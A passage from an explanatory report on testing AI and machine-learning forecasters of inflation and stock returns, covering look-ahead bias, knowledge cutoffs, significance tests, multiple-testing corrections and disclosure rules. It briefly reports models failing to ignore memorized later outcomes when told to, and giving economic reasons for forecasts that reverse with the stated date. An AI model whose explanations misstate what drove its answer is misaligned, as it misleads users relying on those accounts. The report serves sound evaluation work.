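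The ratio rose because the Cleveland Fed's mean squared error fell by more than 80% once inflation calmed down. GPT-4 Turbo's own error hardly changed between the first two periods and was lowest in the live test. Alam and colleagues prefer the ratio because a calmer period should make forecasting easier for everyone, and GPT-4 Turbo gained much less from it than the Cleveland Fed did. Checking whether the model predicted the direction of change gives a similar result and doesn't depend on the level of inflation. The model got the direction wrong in 8 of 12 months after the cutoff and in 7 of 13 months in the live test. Both samples are small, but random guessing would have done about as well or better on average.

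The most direct sign of a leak is in the model's forecasts, dated May 2021, of inflation twelve months later. Inflation hadn't exceeded 5% in the previous ten years, yet 17.5% of the model's answers were 8.6%. The actual figure for May 2022 was 8.53%. Other answers were much lower, so the leak did not affect every forecast, and averaging the answers would have hidden it.

After the cutoff, the model has no memory of the outcome, but it also lacks knowledge of recent conditions, which accounts for part of the decline. By 2025 GPT-4 Turbo lacked more than a year of inflation data, while the Cleveland Fed updated its nowcast daily. GPT-4 Turbo's forecasts for the following twelve months barely changed from one month to the next. When Alam and colleagues added the top ten Bing results to the prompt, the forecasts changed more but did not necessarily become more accurate.

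The experiment therefore can't show how much of the decline came from the model no longer having seen the outcomes and how much from its information being out of date. It also can't show how well a current agent with web access forecasts inflation, since GPT-4 Turbo is several generations old. But someone choosing a forecasting tool from the retrospective scores for the period before April 2023 would have expected accuracy close to that of the Cleveland nowcast, and would have got a tool that was wrong about the direction more often than not.

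### Measuring what a model remembers

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o for economic and financial figures, giving it only each figure's name and date. The model's training data ended in October 2023. Its unemployment rates were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points for months before that cutoff and 0.26 for later months. Its closing values for the S&P 500 were off by 0.6% before the cutoff and 16.9% after. When the researchers showed it a day's front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal* without the date, it named the exact day 47% of the time before the cutoff and 8% after.

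An error measure alone can miss this kind of memory, because any forecast near the latest price will have a small error. When the researchers also supplied the previous two closing values of the S&P 500, the error rose only from 0.50% before the cutoff to 0.64% after, while directional accuracy fell from 81% to 54%.

They also tested the usual precaution of telling the model to ignore later information. GPT-4o was told to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether GDP growth in a given quarter was above 2.5%. It was right for 97.6% of quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of quarters after. There were only six quarters after its real training cutoff, and its accuracy on those was 40%.

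Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that even a poor score under such an instruction would be uninformative. A correct forecast may come from skill or memory, and a wrong one may come from a lack of skill or from a model that remembers the answer but imitates a forecaster of the time. Nobody can tell which from the outputs alone. Failing to extract a memory doesn't prove that it is absent, since another prompt might succeed. Memory also affects tasks that don't look like forecasting. For example, a model whose training text covers the 2008 crisis may rate a cheerful 2007 article about house prices as negative. As a rule of thumb, a task is at risk if an analyst who knew what happened next would answer it differently. Picking out the "important risks" in a filing is therefore at risk, while copying a reported figure is not.

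Memory that a model holds might still not affect its forecasts. Gao and colleagues designed a test for whether it does. They ask about each company and date as in the Kodak example, allowing the answers "up", "down" and "unknown", and read the probabilities that the model assigns to each. The total for "up" and "down" is the lookahead propensity, or LAP. A value near 1 means that the model commits to an answer without any evidence, and a value near 0 means that it abstains. They then fit this equation:

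outcome = *a* + *b* × forecast + *c* × LAP + *d* × (forecast × LAP)

A positive *d* means that the forecasts work better where the model recalls more. In the data on headlines and next-day returns, a one-step improvement in the model's rating of a headline went with a return 0.21 percentage points higher. A rise of one standard deviation in LAP added 0.067 percentage points to that, or about a third. For forecasts of companies' capital spending from earnings calls, the same rise in LAP increased the effect by about 12%.

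Gao and colleagues' recall query contains no headline, but its answers still predicted next-day returns (with a t-statistic of 3.5, which chance rarely produces). This is a good answer to the objection that the model recalls the days with the most press coverage, when headlines may really be more informative. Their finding that *d* was no longer significant in 2024, after the cutoff, is weaker support because LAP was close to zero by then, and one can't detect the effect of something that barely varies.

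Eliseev and Seleznev, at the Bank of Russia, looked for leaks by changing the date in their prompts. One prompt gives the Federal Reserve's interest rate as 3.0%, GDP growth as 3.6% and inflation as 3.5%, sets the date as May 2005, and asks for the interest rate a year later. Another gives the same numbers but sets the date as February 2030. Both tell the model to use no knowledge from after May 2002 apart from the numbers in the prompt, so a model that followed the instruction should answer both the same way. The researchers collected 100 answers to each version for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, and repeated this for forecasts of inflation and GDP growth. All three models they tested, Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, failed this test for all three variables, with especially large gaps between the two sets of answers around the 2007–09 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic.

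A model can fail for reasons other than knowing the outcome. Qwen3's forecasts of GDP growth, for example, varied with the month in the prompt, although large gaps remained when the researchers matched the months. Models' explanations of their forecasts aren't a reliable check either. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave sensible economic reasons for a gloomy forecast dated November 2008, but reasoned the opposite way from the same numbers when the date was 2030.

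Testers also need to know when a model's knowledge ends. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts from each month between January 2023 and September 2026 and marks the first month in which a model's accuracy has dropped to its later, lower level. For GPT-6 Astra that month was June 2026, although OpenAI's stated cutoff is 30 April. For GPT-5.6 Sol it was also June, against a stated cutoff of 16 February. A tester who relied on Sol's stated cutoff would have treated March to May as outside the model's knowledge. The measured dates are uncertain too. Claude Haiku 4.5's matched Anthropic's stated cutoff of February 2025, but resampling the questions gave dates from July 2024 to April 2025.

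Li and colleagues then checked whether this knowledge affected forecasts. Given only a company and a quarter, GPT-5.6 Sol recalled earnings per share (to within 5 cents or 10%, whichever was larger) in 87% of cases published before its knowledge began to decline, and 31% of those published after it had dropped. But when it received past financial data and had to forecast the same earnings, its error grew no more between the two periods than an older model's did on the same questions. Wang likewise found that GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts for 2022 were no better with real company names than without, even though its guesses at how shares had moved that year had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. The knowledge did seem to matter when Li and colleagues had four models rank US shares and funds by expected return. Relative to the older model, their average rank correlation with actual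 returns fell by 0.33 after the cutoff. For Chinese shares and funds it fell by only 0.05, which could be chance. Because the effect varies this much, no standard correction exists, and testers have to check their own task.

### What each remedy leaves unsolved

| Remedy | What it achieves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to ignore later information | Little that anyone can verify | The memory stays in the model |
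| Hiding names and dates | Makes recall harder | Other details can identify the company |
| Models trained only on text up to a date | Removes memory of later events | These models are much smaller than the ones people use |
| Testing after the cutoff | Avoids memory, if the date is right | Few outcomes; leaks through data and search |
| Live test | Keeps the outcome out completely | Slow, and nobody can rerun it |

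Fine-tuning a model to forget later events has the same weakness as telling it to ignore them. Nobody can tell from the outside whether the model has lost the information or only stopped producing it.

Models can identify companies even when their names are hidden. Lopez-Lira and colleagues took the opening remarks from earnings calls and replaced every company name, number, place and date with a placeholder. GPT-4o still identified the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the correct quarter of 2018 from remarks about production bottlenecks and a large order. It identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Hiding more would remove information that a forecaster needs. A gap between named and anonymous results is also hard to interpret, because real names can distract a model as well as help it. Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite a study in which forecasts were better with anonymized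 headlines than with the originals, even for dates inside the training period.

Training a model only on text from before the forecast date directly addresses the problem of memorized outcomes, but such models have been small. Gao and colleagues describe a recent example with 4 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in date order. Eliseev and Seleznev note that date-limited models have been several orders of magnitude smaller than modern ones. A fair test of such a model therefore gives little information about the agent an investor would actually use.

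Testing after the cutoff keeps the full-sized model but leaves few outcomes. Some researchers use a short period after the cutoff to confirm results from a long period before it, and Lopez-Lira and colleagues show why this fails. Suppose a model has no skill, but memory raises its directional accuracy before the cutoff to 58%. On 50 forecasts after the cutoff, it should score about 50%, give or take 7 points. The 8-point drop is barely larger than the noise, so the tester would probably conclude that nothing had changed. If the period after the cutoff is long enough to be informative, its results should be the main ones reported.

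Only a live test fully prevents all the leaks above. Researchers have begun to run live tests on economic statistics, for example in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026). The main drawback is that they are slow. A monthly statistic gives twelve outcomes a year, so a model may be out of date before it has a useful record. As Wang points out, each trading day also happens only once, so an agent built next year can never be tested live on the same days as today's agents. Backtests will therefore stay in use, at least for weeding out bad ideas early.

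### A checklist for testers

1. Write down the exact time of each forecast and the figure that will settle it, including which release of an economic statistic counts.
2. Take the list of companies from a source dated at the start of the test, and keep the ones that later shrank or failed.
3. Record when each input became public. If a headline has a date but no time, follow Wang's rule and treat it as arriving at the end of that day. Use first releases of economic data.
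4. Cut off the live web in any retrospective test. Jiang and colleagues built an archive of 3.4 million document versions, each with the time it became available, and applied the cutoff to searches, downloads and stored results alike.
5. Check the program for leaks by replacing every price and headline after some day with random ones. Nothing that the agent received up to that day should change. Wang planted 48 leaks and caught all of them this way, but only when the chosen days were ones on which the agent made decisions. With days at fixed points in the period, the check missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data.
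6. Ask the model for the outcomes directly, giving only names and dates. Find the month in which its recall drops, and don't rely on the vendor's stated cutoff.
7. Use forecasts from after that month as the main result. Report earlier ones separately, and don't count them as evidence of skill.
8. Save the prompts and raw answers before collecting the outcomes. For *Calibration-Induced Degeneracy in LLM Financial Forecasting* (2026), researchers froze their market data only after all the model's outputs were final. They also stored digital fingerprints of their files, short codes that change if anyone alters a file.
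9. Start a live record as soon as the design is final. Note the exact model version, and publish each forecast or lodge it with someone else before the outcome exists.

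## How long a track record must be to show skill

A live record removes look-ahead bias but not luck. One of any two forecasters will have the smaller error in a given sample, even if they are equally good in the long run. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, imagines comparing two sets of US inflation forecasts, one from a survey of professionals and one worked out from bond prices. If the mean squared error is 1.80 for the survey and 1.92 for the bond-price forecasts, the survey was more accurate in that sample but may not be in another.

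### The Diebold–Mariano test

Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test for this problem in 1995. It has five steps:

1. For each period, compute the loss of each forecast. This is usually the squared error, but any measure that suits the user will do.
2. Subtract the method's loss from the baseline's. The result, *d*, is the method's gain for that period, and it is negative when the baseline was closer.
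3. Average the gains over all *T* periods.
4. Estimate the standard error of that average. If the gains are unrelated to each other, this is their standard deviation divided by √*T*.
5. Divide the average by its standard error to get *t*. If the two forecasts are equally accurate in the long run, *t* falls outside ±2 only about 5% of the time.

Suppose an automated analyst forecasts inflation for 24 months. Its squared error is lower than the baseline's by 0.02 on average, and the monthly differences have a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error is 0.10/√24, or 0.0204, so *t* is 0.98. An analyst with no advantage would do at least this well about one time in six. If the baseline's mean squared error was 0.10, the same record gives a skill score of 20%, which would look excellent in a table of results.

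If the gain continued at that rate, *t* would reach 2 after 100 months on average, so an analyst with exactly this advantage would have only an even chance of passing the test by then. To have an 80% chance, it would need about 196 months, or 16 years.

The test needs only the forecasts and the outcomes, so it works for a survey or for a commercial agent whose workings are secret. It assumes that the gains have a stable average and variance, and that the correlation between two gains depends only on how far apart they are in time. These assumptions can fail, as in the GPT-4 Turbo experiment on inflation, where the Cleveland Fed's errors shrank a lot once inflation calmed down. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show that when a method's advantage changes over time, the usual standard error comes out too large, so a tester will almost never declare a false winner but may miss a real one. Diebold recommends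 plotting the gains before trusting the result, which would reveal a change like the one in the inflation experiment.

Diebold also objects to a common use of his own test, which is to choose between models by testing them out of sample. He argues that setting years aside wastes information and gives poor protection against overfitting, and that standard comparisons using all the data do better. Those comparisons need a statistical model whose fit the researcher can measure, which a user of a commercial language model doesn't have. But the test suits a live record of forecasts, which is what he and Mariano designed it for.

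### Forecasts that share the same surprise

Step 4 needs a correction when forecast periods overlap. Suppose the analyst forecasts inflation three months ahead, every month. The January forecast covers February to April and the February forecast covers March to May, so an oil shock in March spoils both. The gains are then correlated, and the variance of their average is

(1/*T*) × (γ₀ + 2γ₁ + 2γ₂ + … + 2γ₍ₕ₋₁₎)

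where γ₀ is the variance of the gains, γ₁ is the covariance between gains one month apart, and so on, and *h* is the number of months ahead. The sum stops at *h* − 1 because good forecasts made *h* or more months apart have no surprises in common. In short samples this estimate can even come out negative, so most software gives the distant terms less weight.

If gains one month apart have a correlation of 2/3 and gains two months apart have a correlation of 1/3, the variance of the average gain triples. The standard error in the example rises to 0.035, and *t* drops from 0.98 to 0.57. The 24 forecasts contain as much evidence as eight independent ones. By the same reasoning, two years of monthly forecasts that each look a year ahead contain about as much evidence as two independent forecasts.

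Forecasts for many companies in one earnings season have a similar problem. If the dollar rises sharply in a quarter, hundreds of exporters will miss the consensus together, and an agent that happened to be gloomy about exporters will look brilliant. When *n* gains all have a correlation of ρ with each other, they are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 500 companies and a correlation of only 0.05, that is 19. Adding more companies barely helps, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ, or 20 here. Suppose the agent's average gain over the 500 companies is a tenth of a standard deviation. Treating the forecasts as independent gives a *t* of 2.2, while the correct figure is about 0.4.

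Testers can deal with this by averaging the gains within each season and running the Diebold–Mariano test on the seasonal averages. Eight seasons then count as eight observations, however many companies the agent covered.

### Alpha, the Sharpe ratio and the calendar

The test of an investment record starts with a factor regression, which separates selection skill from what the market and known styles paid. Wang fits this equation to an agent's daily returns:

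*r* = α + β₁ × market + β₂ × size + β₃ × growth + β₄ × momentum + ε

Here *r* is the agent's return minus the Treasury bill return. The market factor is the return of a fund that tracks the S&P 500, minus the Treasury bill return. The size factor is the return of small companies' stocks minus that fund's return, the growth factor is the Nasdaq 100's return minus that fund's return, and the momentum factor is the return of recent winners minus that of recent losers. Each β is the agent's exposure to one factor, α is the average return that the exposures don't explain, and ε is the remaining daily noise.

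Suppose Treasury bills pay 4% in a year, the index fund returns 14%, and an agent returns 17%. The agent's market exposure is 1.1, so the market contributed 1.1 × 10% = 11%. Its growth exposure is 0.5, and growth shares beat the index by 4 points that year, which contributed another 2%. With the 4% from bills, these add up to 17%, so the agent's alpha is zero even though it beat the index by three points. An investor could have earned the same return by borrowing a little and buying the index fund and a growth fund.

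The Sharpe ratio measures return per unit of risk. The annual ratio is the average return above Treasury bills divided by the standard deviation of that return, multiplied by the square root of the number of periods in a year. If a fund earns 0.5% a month above bills with a standard deviation of 3%, its annual Sharpe ratio is (0.5/3) × √12, or 0.58.

The *t* statistic for the average return is the same ratio multiplied by the square root of the total number of periods. As Harvey and Liu (2015), in *Backtesting*, point out, it therefore follows directly from the Sharpe ratio:

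*t* = annual Sharpe ratio × √years

| Annual Sharpe ratio | Years until *t* = 2 | Years until *t* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 44 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 2¼ |

Recording returns daily instead of monthly doesn't shorten these times. It gives more observations, but each has a smaller average relative to its noise, and the two effects cancel. The US stock market has an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.38, based on the monthly figure from the discussion of small skill scores, so it takes about 28 years of returns to show that shares beat Treasury bills.

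The formula also gives the standard error of the Sharpe ratio, which is roughly 1/√years (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014, *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*). After one year, a measured ratio of 1 therefore has a 95% interval of about −1 to 3. Wang estimated the same interval for 26 runs of trading agents by resampling their daily returns, and the median width was 3.9.

For selection skill, the same arithmetic applies to alpha divided by the volatility of ε, a ratio that investors call the information ratio. In Wang's benchmark of trading agents, the median standard error of alpha after about one year was 7.2%. If an agent's true alpha is 3% a year, which would be excellent for a professional manager, its expected *t* after one year is 0.42. The standard error shrinks with the square root of time, so *t* reaches 2 when

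3 × √years / 7.2 = 2

which gives 23 years. No vendor will keep a language model in service for that long.

If an agent held more companies and hedged its factor exposures, so that the standard error after one year was 3%, the same alpha would take four years to detect instead of 23. Most of the 23 years is therefore due to how concentrated the holdings are, and an investor who wants evidence sooner can ask for a less concentrated portfolio.

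### The best of many attempts

The threshold of 2 is meant for someone who tests one strategy. A developer of trading agents usually tries dozens of prompts, models and trading rules, and shows investors the best.

Bailey and colleagues calculated how good the best result will look when none of the strategies has any skill. If *N* independent strategies each produce a *t* drawn from a standard normal distribution, the expected maximum is approximately

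0.423 × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + 0.577 × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(*Ne*))

where Z⁻¹(*p*) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability *p*, and *e* is 2.718. For *N* = 100, the two Z⁻¹ values are 2.33 and 2.68, so the expected best is 2.53 standard errors above zero. Dividing by the square root of the length of the backtest in years turns this into a Sharpe ratio.

| Skill-free strategies tried | Expected best *t* | Best Sharpe ratio, 1-year backtest | 5-year backtest | 10-year backtest |
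|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 1.03 |

Bailey and colleagues calculate that with five years of data, a developer who makes more than about 45 independent attempts should expect to find a Sharpe ratio of 1 even without skill. The finance professor Campbell Harvey (2015) made the same point with a chart of 200 random series. Each series had an average return of zero and a volatility of 15%, and the best had a Sharpe ratio of 1 and a *t* of 2.91, close to the 2.77 that the formula gives for 200 attempts.

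Selection can also happen without a developer. If none of the agents in Robinhood's 150,000 accounts had any skill and their results were independent, about 200 would still have a *t* above 3, and the owners of those agents would be the ones publicizing their results.

Harvey and Liu correct for the number of strategies tried. If a single skill-free strategy has probability *p* of looking at least as good as the one observed, the best of *N* has probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. In their example, a strategy has a Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over 20 years, for which *p* is 0.0008. If it was the best of 200, the corrected probability is 0.15. A single strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.32 would have the same probability, so the correction removes almost 60% of the original ratio. Harvey and Liu think the common practice of halving every backtested Sharpe ratio is a mistake, because it is too lenient on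 marginal results and too hard on strong ones. By the same calculation, a Sharpe ratio of 1 over 20 years loses only about 30%.

How strict a correction for multiple tests should be depends on how much a false discovery would cost the investor. Harvey and Liu apply three standard corrections to six strategies, five of which pass the usual 5% test individually. Only one strategy survives the strictest correction, which multiplies every *p* by the number of tests. Four survive a correction that limits the expected proportion of false discoveries instead of trying to prevent every one. An investor putting everything into one strategy needs the strict version, while a fund that spreads its money over many could accept the lenient one.

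The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and Lopez de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, introduced, combines the correction for selection with one for returns that don't follow a bell curve. It is the probability that the true Sharpe ratio is above zero, given how many attempts the developer made:

DSR = Φ[(*S* − *S*₀) × √(*T* − 1) / √(1 − *g*₃*S* + (*g*₄ − 1)*S*²/4)]

*S* is the Sharpe ratio per period (not annualised) over *T* periods, and Φ is the normal distribution function. *S*₀ is the highest Sharpe ratio expected from *N* attempts without skill. It equals the expected maximum above multiplied by the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all attempts. *g*₃ and *g*₄ are the skewness and kurtosis of the returns, which are 0 and 3 for a normal distribution.

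Suppose a developer tries 100 agents on five years of monthly data, and the best has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5, or 0.433 a month. If the agents' Sharpe ratios vary only as much as luck would produce, *S*₀ is 0.327. If returns are also normally distributed, the deflated ratio is 78%, well below the 95% that testers usually want. It would be 99.9% if the test ignored the other 99 agents. If the best agent instead tends to make small gains and occasional large losses, with a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 6, the deflated ratio falls to 74%.

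The weak point of all these corrections is *N*, the number of attempts. Only the developer knows it, and a hundred versions of one prompt that buy mostly the same shares count as far fewer than a hundred independent attempts. Academic research has the same problem on a larger scale. Harvey and Liu cite a count of at least 316 factors that researchers have tested as explanations of share returns, and many more failed and were never published. *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns* (Harvey, Liu and Zhu, 2016) therefore recommends requiring a *t* above 3.0 for a new factor. At that threshold, the agent with a 3% alpha would need 52 years instead of 23.

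### What trading costs take from a real edge

A strategy can pass a statistical test before trading costs and still lose money. Wang had GPT-5.6 Luna score the tone of each day's headlines, and ranked shares by the score. The ranking had a correlation of 0.021 with the next day's returns (*t* = 2.5). But a trader following it would have replaced 82% of the top group every day. Wang calculated that a cost of 2.7 basis points (0.027%) on each purchase and sale would have cancelled the difference in return between the top and bottom groups.

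The annual cost of a portfolio is

2 × share replaced per day × cost per side × 252 trading days

The factor of 2 is there because each replacement involves a sale and a purchase. If the trader buys the top group and sells the bottom group short, and both change equally fast, the costs double. At 2.7 basis points per side, costs are 2 × 2 × 0.82 × 2.7, or about 9 basis points a day, which equals the strategy's edge before costs (about 22% a year). At 5 basis points per side, which is still low, costs rise to 16 basis points a day and the strategy loses about 19% a year.

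Trading less often would cut costs. If the trader replaced 5% of each group a day, costs at 5 basis points would be about 2.5% a year. But the score predicted the next day's return, so a trader who held the shares for a month would lose most of the benefit. Costs are also much easier to measure than skill. An investor can learn what an agent pays per trade and how often it trades within a few weeks, and so rule out an expensive agent long before knowing whether it can pick shares.

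### Rules for presenting a record

CFA Institute's *Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS®) for Firms* (2019) sets out voluntary rules for investment firms that show their results to clients. A firm that follows them must initially show at least five years of annual results, or all results since the start if the strategy is younger, and then add a year at a time until it reaches ten. It must put every fee-paying account it manages at its own discretion into at least one composite, a group of accounts with the same strategy, so that it can't show only its best accounts. It must also keep a closed strategy on its list of strategies for at least five years.

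A firm must report returns on money it actually managed, after trading costs. It may not annualize a return for a period shorter than a year, or combine backtested and real returns in one continuous record, a common way to present a new trading product. The benchmark must match the strategy and include dividends. Independent verification is optional, but CFA Institute strongly recommends it.

A new firm can take over an old firm's record only if nearly all the decision-makers moved to it and the decision process stayed intact. By the same reasoning, a trading agent's record does not carry over when its vendor replaces the underlying language model, because the old record came from a different decision-maker.

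A track record that follows GIPS rules is honest but can still be too short to show skill. With a standard error of 7.2% after one year, an agent with a true alpha of 3% a year would have an expected *t* of 0.9 after the five years GIPS initially requires and 1.3 after ten.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates how registered investment advisers advertise. Its marketing rule (Federal Register, 2021) bans untrue statements and requires advisers to have a reasonable basis for believing they can substantiate any material fact they state if the SEC asks. Advisers must also choose the results and time periods they show in a fair and balanced way, and keep the working papers behind every return they publish.

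The rule treats backtests as hypothetical performance, which the law firm Troutman Pepper (2022) summarises as results that none of the adviser's portfolios achieved, including model portfolios and projected returns. Advisers may advertise such results if they have procedures to ensure that the numbers are relevant to the intended audience's likely finances and goals, and if they explain the assumptions and risks. This is hard to do on a public website, which anyone can read. Regulatory Compliance Watch lists the adviser Linden Thomas among the firms that the SEC has pursued for showing hypothetical results to a mass audience. It also lists Macroclimate, which failed to save earlier versions of its web pages.

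The SEC's first case under the new rule, in August 2023, was against Titan, an online adviser that had advertised "annualized" returns of up to 2,700% for a cryptocurrency strategy. Titan calculated the figure by assuming that the strategy's first three weeks would repeat for a year. A three-week gain of about 21% would produce that figure.

In March 2024 the SEC announced its first settlements over false claims about AI, with the advisers Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had advertised that it used machine learning and its clients' data to predict which companies would do well, but the SEC found that it did not have that capability. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. The firms paid a combined $400,000 in penalties without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC objected to what they said about their technology, so the cases don't show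 whether AI forecasts work, and an adviser can truthfully advertise that it uses a language model and still have no skill.

Publishing forecasts in advance helps with the multiple-attempts problem as well as look-ahead bias. Bailey and colleagues describe how Leinweber and Sisk presented an investment strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results six months later. However many strategies they had tried before the conference, the later results tested only one, so the ordinary threshold of 2 applied. But a vendor could secretly timestamp 100 forecasts and reveal only the best. The timestamps therefore have to be public from the start, or be held by a third party who will report how many there were.

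### Whether the hurdles are too high

Most skilled investors also fail to meet these thresholds. An agent with a true alpha of 3% and Wang's standard error has about a one-in-seven chance of reaching a *t* of 2 after five years, and about a one-in-fifty chance of reaching 3. A low *t* over a short record is therefore weak evidence for or against an agent's skill.

The way out is to test something that happens more often than a year of returns. Suppose an agent predicts whether each company's earnings surprise will be above or below the median for its sector, so that guessing is right half the time. If the agent is right 55% of the time, then after *n* independent predictions

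*t* = (0.55 − 0.50) × √*n* / 0.5 = 0.1 × √*n*

and 400 predictions are enough for a *t* of 2. An agent that makes one such prediction a month needs 33 years. One that covers 400 companies could get there in a single quarter.

The predictions must be close to independent, which is why the test compares companies within a sector. A shock that hits all exporters also moves the sector median, so it cancels out. Without this comparison, a correlation of 0.05 between companies would make a season of 400 predictions only as informative as 19 independent ones, and the test would take over five years. Some correlation usually remains. Wang scored 9,101 purchases and sales by the share's return relative to the market over the next five days, and treated all decisions on the same day as one cluster. The average had a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. If a large company's five-day return relative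 to the market has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, the 9,101 decisions gave the same precision as about 1,600 independent ones.

The many small tests can show fairly quickly whether an agent's forecasts are informative, but it takes much longer to tell from the return record whether anyone can earn money from them. A user who only needs forecasts can stop after the small tests.

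The probability that an agent has skill depends partly on how plausible skill was beforehand, so even a *t* of 2 doesn't make skill 95% likely. Suppose an investor thinks that 10% of agents like this one are right 55% of the time and the rest are guessing. If the agent gets 220 of 400 independent predictions right, the result is 7.4 times as likely from a skilled agent as from a guesser, and the investor's estimate should rise from 10% to 45%. Another 400 independent predictions with the same hit rate would raise it to 86%. By comparison, five years of returns with a measured alpha of 3% would raise the estimate from 10% to only about 15%, assuming the true alpha is either 3% or zero.

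## Testing machine-learning forecasts of stock returns

A program that forecasts returns on thousands of shares every month produces evidence much faster than a single portfolio does. Economists have run such programs on decades of US data, and the results are the best evidence that automated analysts can forecast share returns. But these are backtests, so it matters how much of the profit an investor could have kept and how much is still available.

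### Thirty years of forecasts for thousands of shares

*Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (Gu, Kelly and Xiu, 2018) compared 13 forecasting methods on almost 30,000 US shares from 1957 to 2016. The paper appeared in a journal in 2020, and later researchers routinely compare their results with it.

For each share, the models received 94 characteristics, such as market value, recent returns and the book-to-market ratio (accounting value divided by market value). Gu and colleagues used each characteristic on its own and multiplied by each of eight economic variables from Welch and Goyal's work, because a characteristic may matter more in some economic conditions than in others. With 74 industry indicators, that made 94 × 9 + 74 = 920 inputs. To avoid look-ahead bias, they delayed the use of quarterly accounts by at least four months and annual accounts by at least six.

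Gu and colleagues fitted the models on the first 18 years of data and used the next 12 to choose settings such as each model's complexity. They tested the models on data from 1987 to 2016, refitting them once a year. The skill scores below compare each method with a forecast of zero. If they had compared each method with the share's own past average instead, every score would have been about three percentage points higher.

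| Method | All shares | Largest 1,000 | Smallest 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression, 920 inputs | −3.46% | −11.28% | −1.30% |
| Regression on size, book-to-market and momentum | 0.16% | 0.31% | 0.17% |
| Regression with a penalty on large weights (elastic net) | 0.11% | 0.25% | 0.20% |
| Curves for each input, no interactions | 0.19% | 0.14% | 0.30% |
| Random forest | 0.33% | 0.63% | 0.35% |
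| Neural network, three layers | 0.40% | 0.70% | 0.45% |

Ordinary regression on all 920 inputs failed for the same reason as Welch and Goyal's kitchen-sink regression. The regression on three characteristics is a much tougher baseline, because earlier studies had already shown that those three worked. The neural network's score was two and a half times that baseline's. In a Diebold–Mariano test on monthly averages across shares, its lead had a *t* of 2.13, while the random forest's was 1.64. Gu and colleagues also set a stricter threshold of 2.64 to allow for 12 comparisons, and no method reached it against this baseline.

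The portfolio results look stronger. Each month, a long-short portfolio buys the tenth of shares with the highest forecasts and sells short the tenth with the lowest. With positions in proportion to market value, the neural network's portfolio had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.35, compared with 0.61 for the three-characteristic regression. With equal amounts in every share, the ratios were 2.45 and 0.83. A score of 0.40% can produce these ratios because each group contains hundreds of shares, whose unpredictable movements largely cancel out. Over 30 years, a Sharpe ratio of 1.35 has a *t* of about 7.4, which is too high to be explained by luck. An investor who used the neural network's forecasts to move in and out of the S&P 500 would have had a Sharpe ratio of 0.77, compared with 0.51 for holding the index throughout. All these figures are before trading costs.

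### Why trees and neural networks beat regression

A linear regression gives each input one weight and uses the same weight for every share. A decision tree can first separate small companies from large ones and then treat last month's return differently in each group. A neural network does something similar with layers of weighted sums, setting negative sums to zero between layers so that one input can switch off the effect of another.

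These interactions seem to explain most of the advantage. The method that fitted a separate curve to each input but left out interactions scored only 0.19%. In the three-layer network's forecasts, small shares that had fallen last month tended to rebound and those that had risen tended to fall back, with an almost straight-line relation between the two months' returns. Among large shares, the effect came mainly from those that had risen, so a single weight on last month's return can't describe both patterns.

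Linear regression can also miss an input's effect entirely. The penalised regression found no relationship between volatility and future returns, while the three-layer network forecast about 3% a year less for a share at the 80th percentile of volatility than for one at the median. Gu and colleagues also tested the methods on simulated data with a known relationship. Linear methods did best when the relationship was linear, and trees and networks did best when it included interactions.

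More complexity helped only up to a point. Networks with four or five layers did no better than those with three, and the best trees were small. Israel, Kelly and Moskowitz (2020), in *Can Machines "Learn" Finance?*, argue that finance differs markedly from the fields where machine learning has excelled. Researchers can't collect more months of stock-market history the way image-recognition developers can collect more pictures. Each month's data also contains very little signal, so a flexible model easily learns noise. Gu and colleagues limited this by stopping training early and averaging networks trained from different random starting points.

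### How much an investor could have kept

Recent price trends were the most useful inputs in nearly every model, followed by how easily a share trades and its volatility. Price trends change every month, so a portfolio based on them has to change too. Shares that are hard to trade are also expensive to buy and often hard to sell short.

Gu and colleagues found that their best methods scored higher on the 1,000 largest companies than on the smallest. That is reassuring about accuracy, but small shares may still offer more profit, because a skill score is relative to a share's own volatility. If large shares have a monthly volatility of 8% and small ones 20%, a score of 0.70% on the large shares means that forecasts typically differ from zero by about 0.7 percentage points, while a score of 0.45% on the small ones means about 1.3 points. The forecasts for small shares would therefore offer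 almost twice as much profit on paper, despite being less accurate. The gap between the equal-weighted and value-weighted Sharpe ratios also suggests that small shares offer more profit.

*Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions* (Avramov, Cheng and Metzker, 2023) found that the profits of machine-learning strategies fell considerably when microcaps (the smallest listed companies) and financially distressed firms were excluded. This limited the test to shares that were relatively cheap to trade, as Advisor Perspectives' *The Promise of Machine Learning* (2023) explains. Profits also fell when the researchers left out periods of high market volatility, when it is riskier to trade against mispricing. Reasonable trading costs reduced profits further, because the strategies traded a lot and took extreme positions. But the signals remained profitable in recent years, and also for investors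 who only bought shares and did no short selling.

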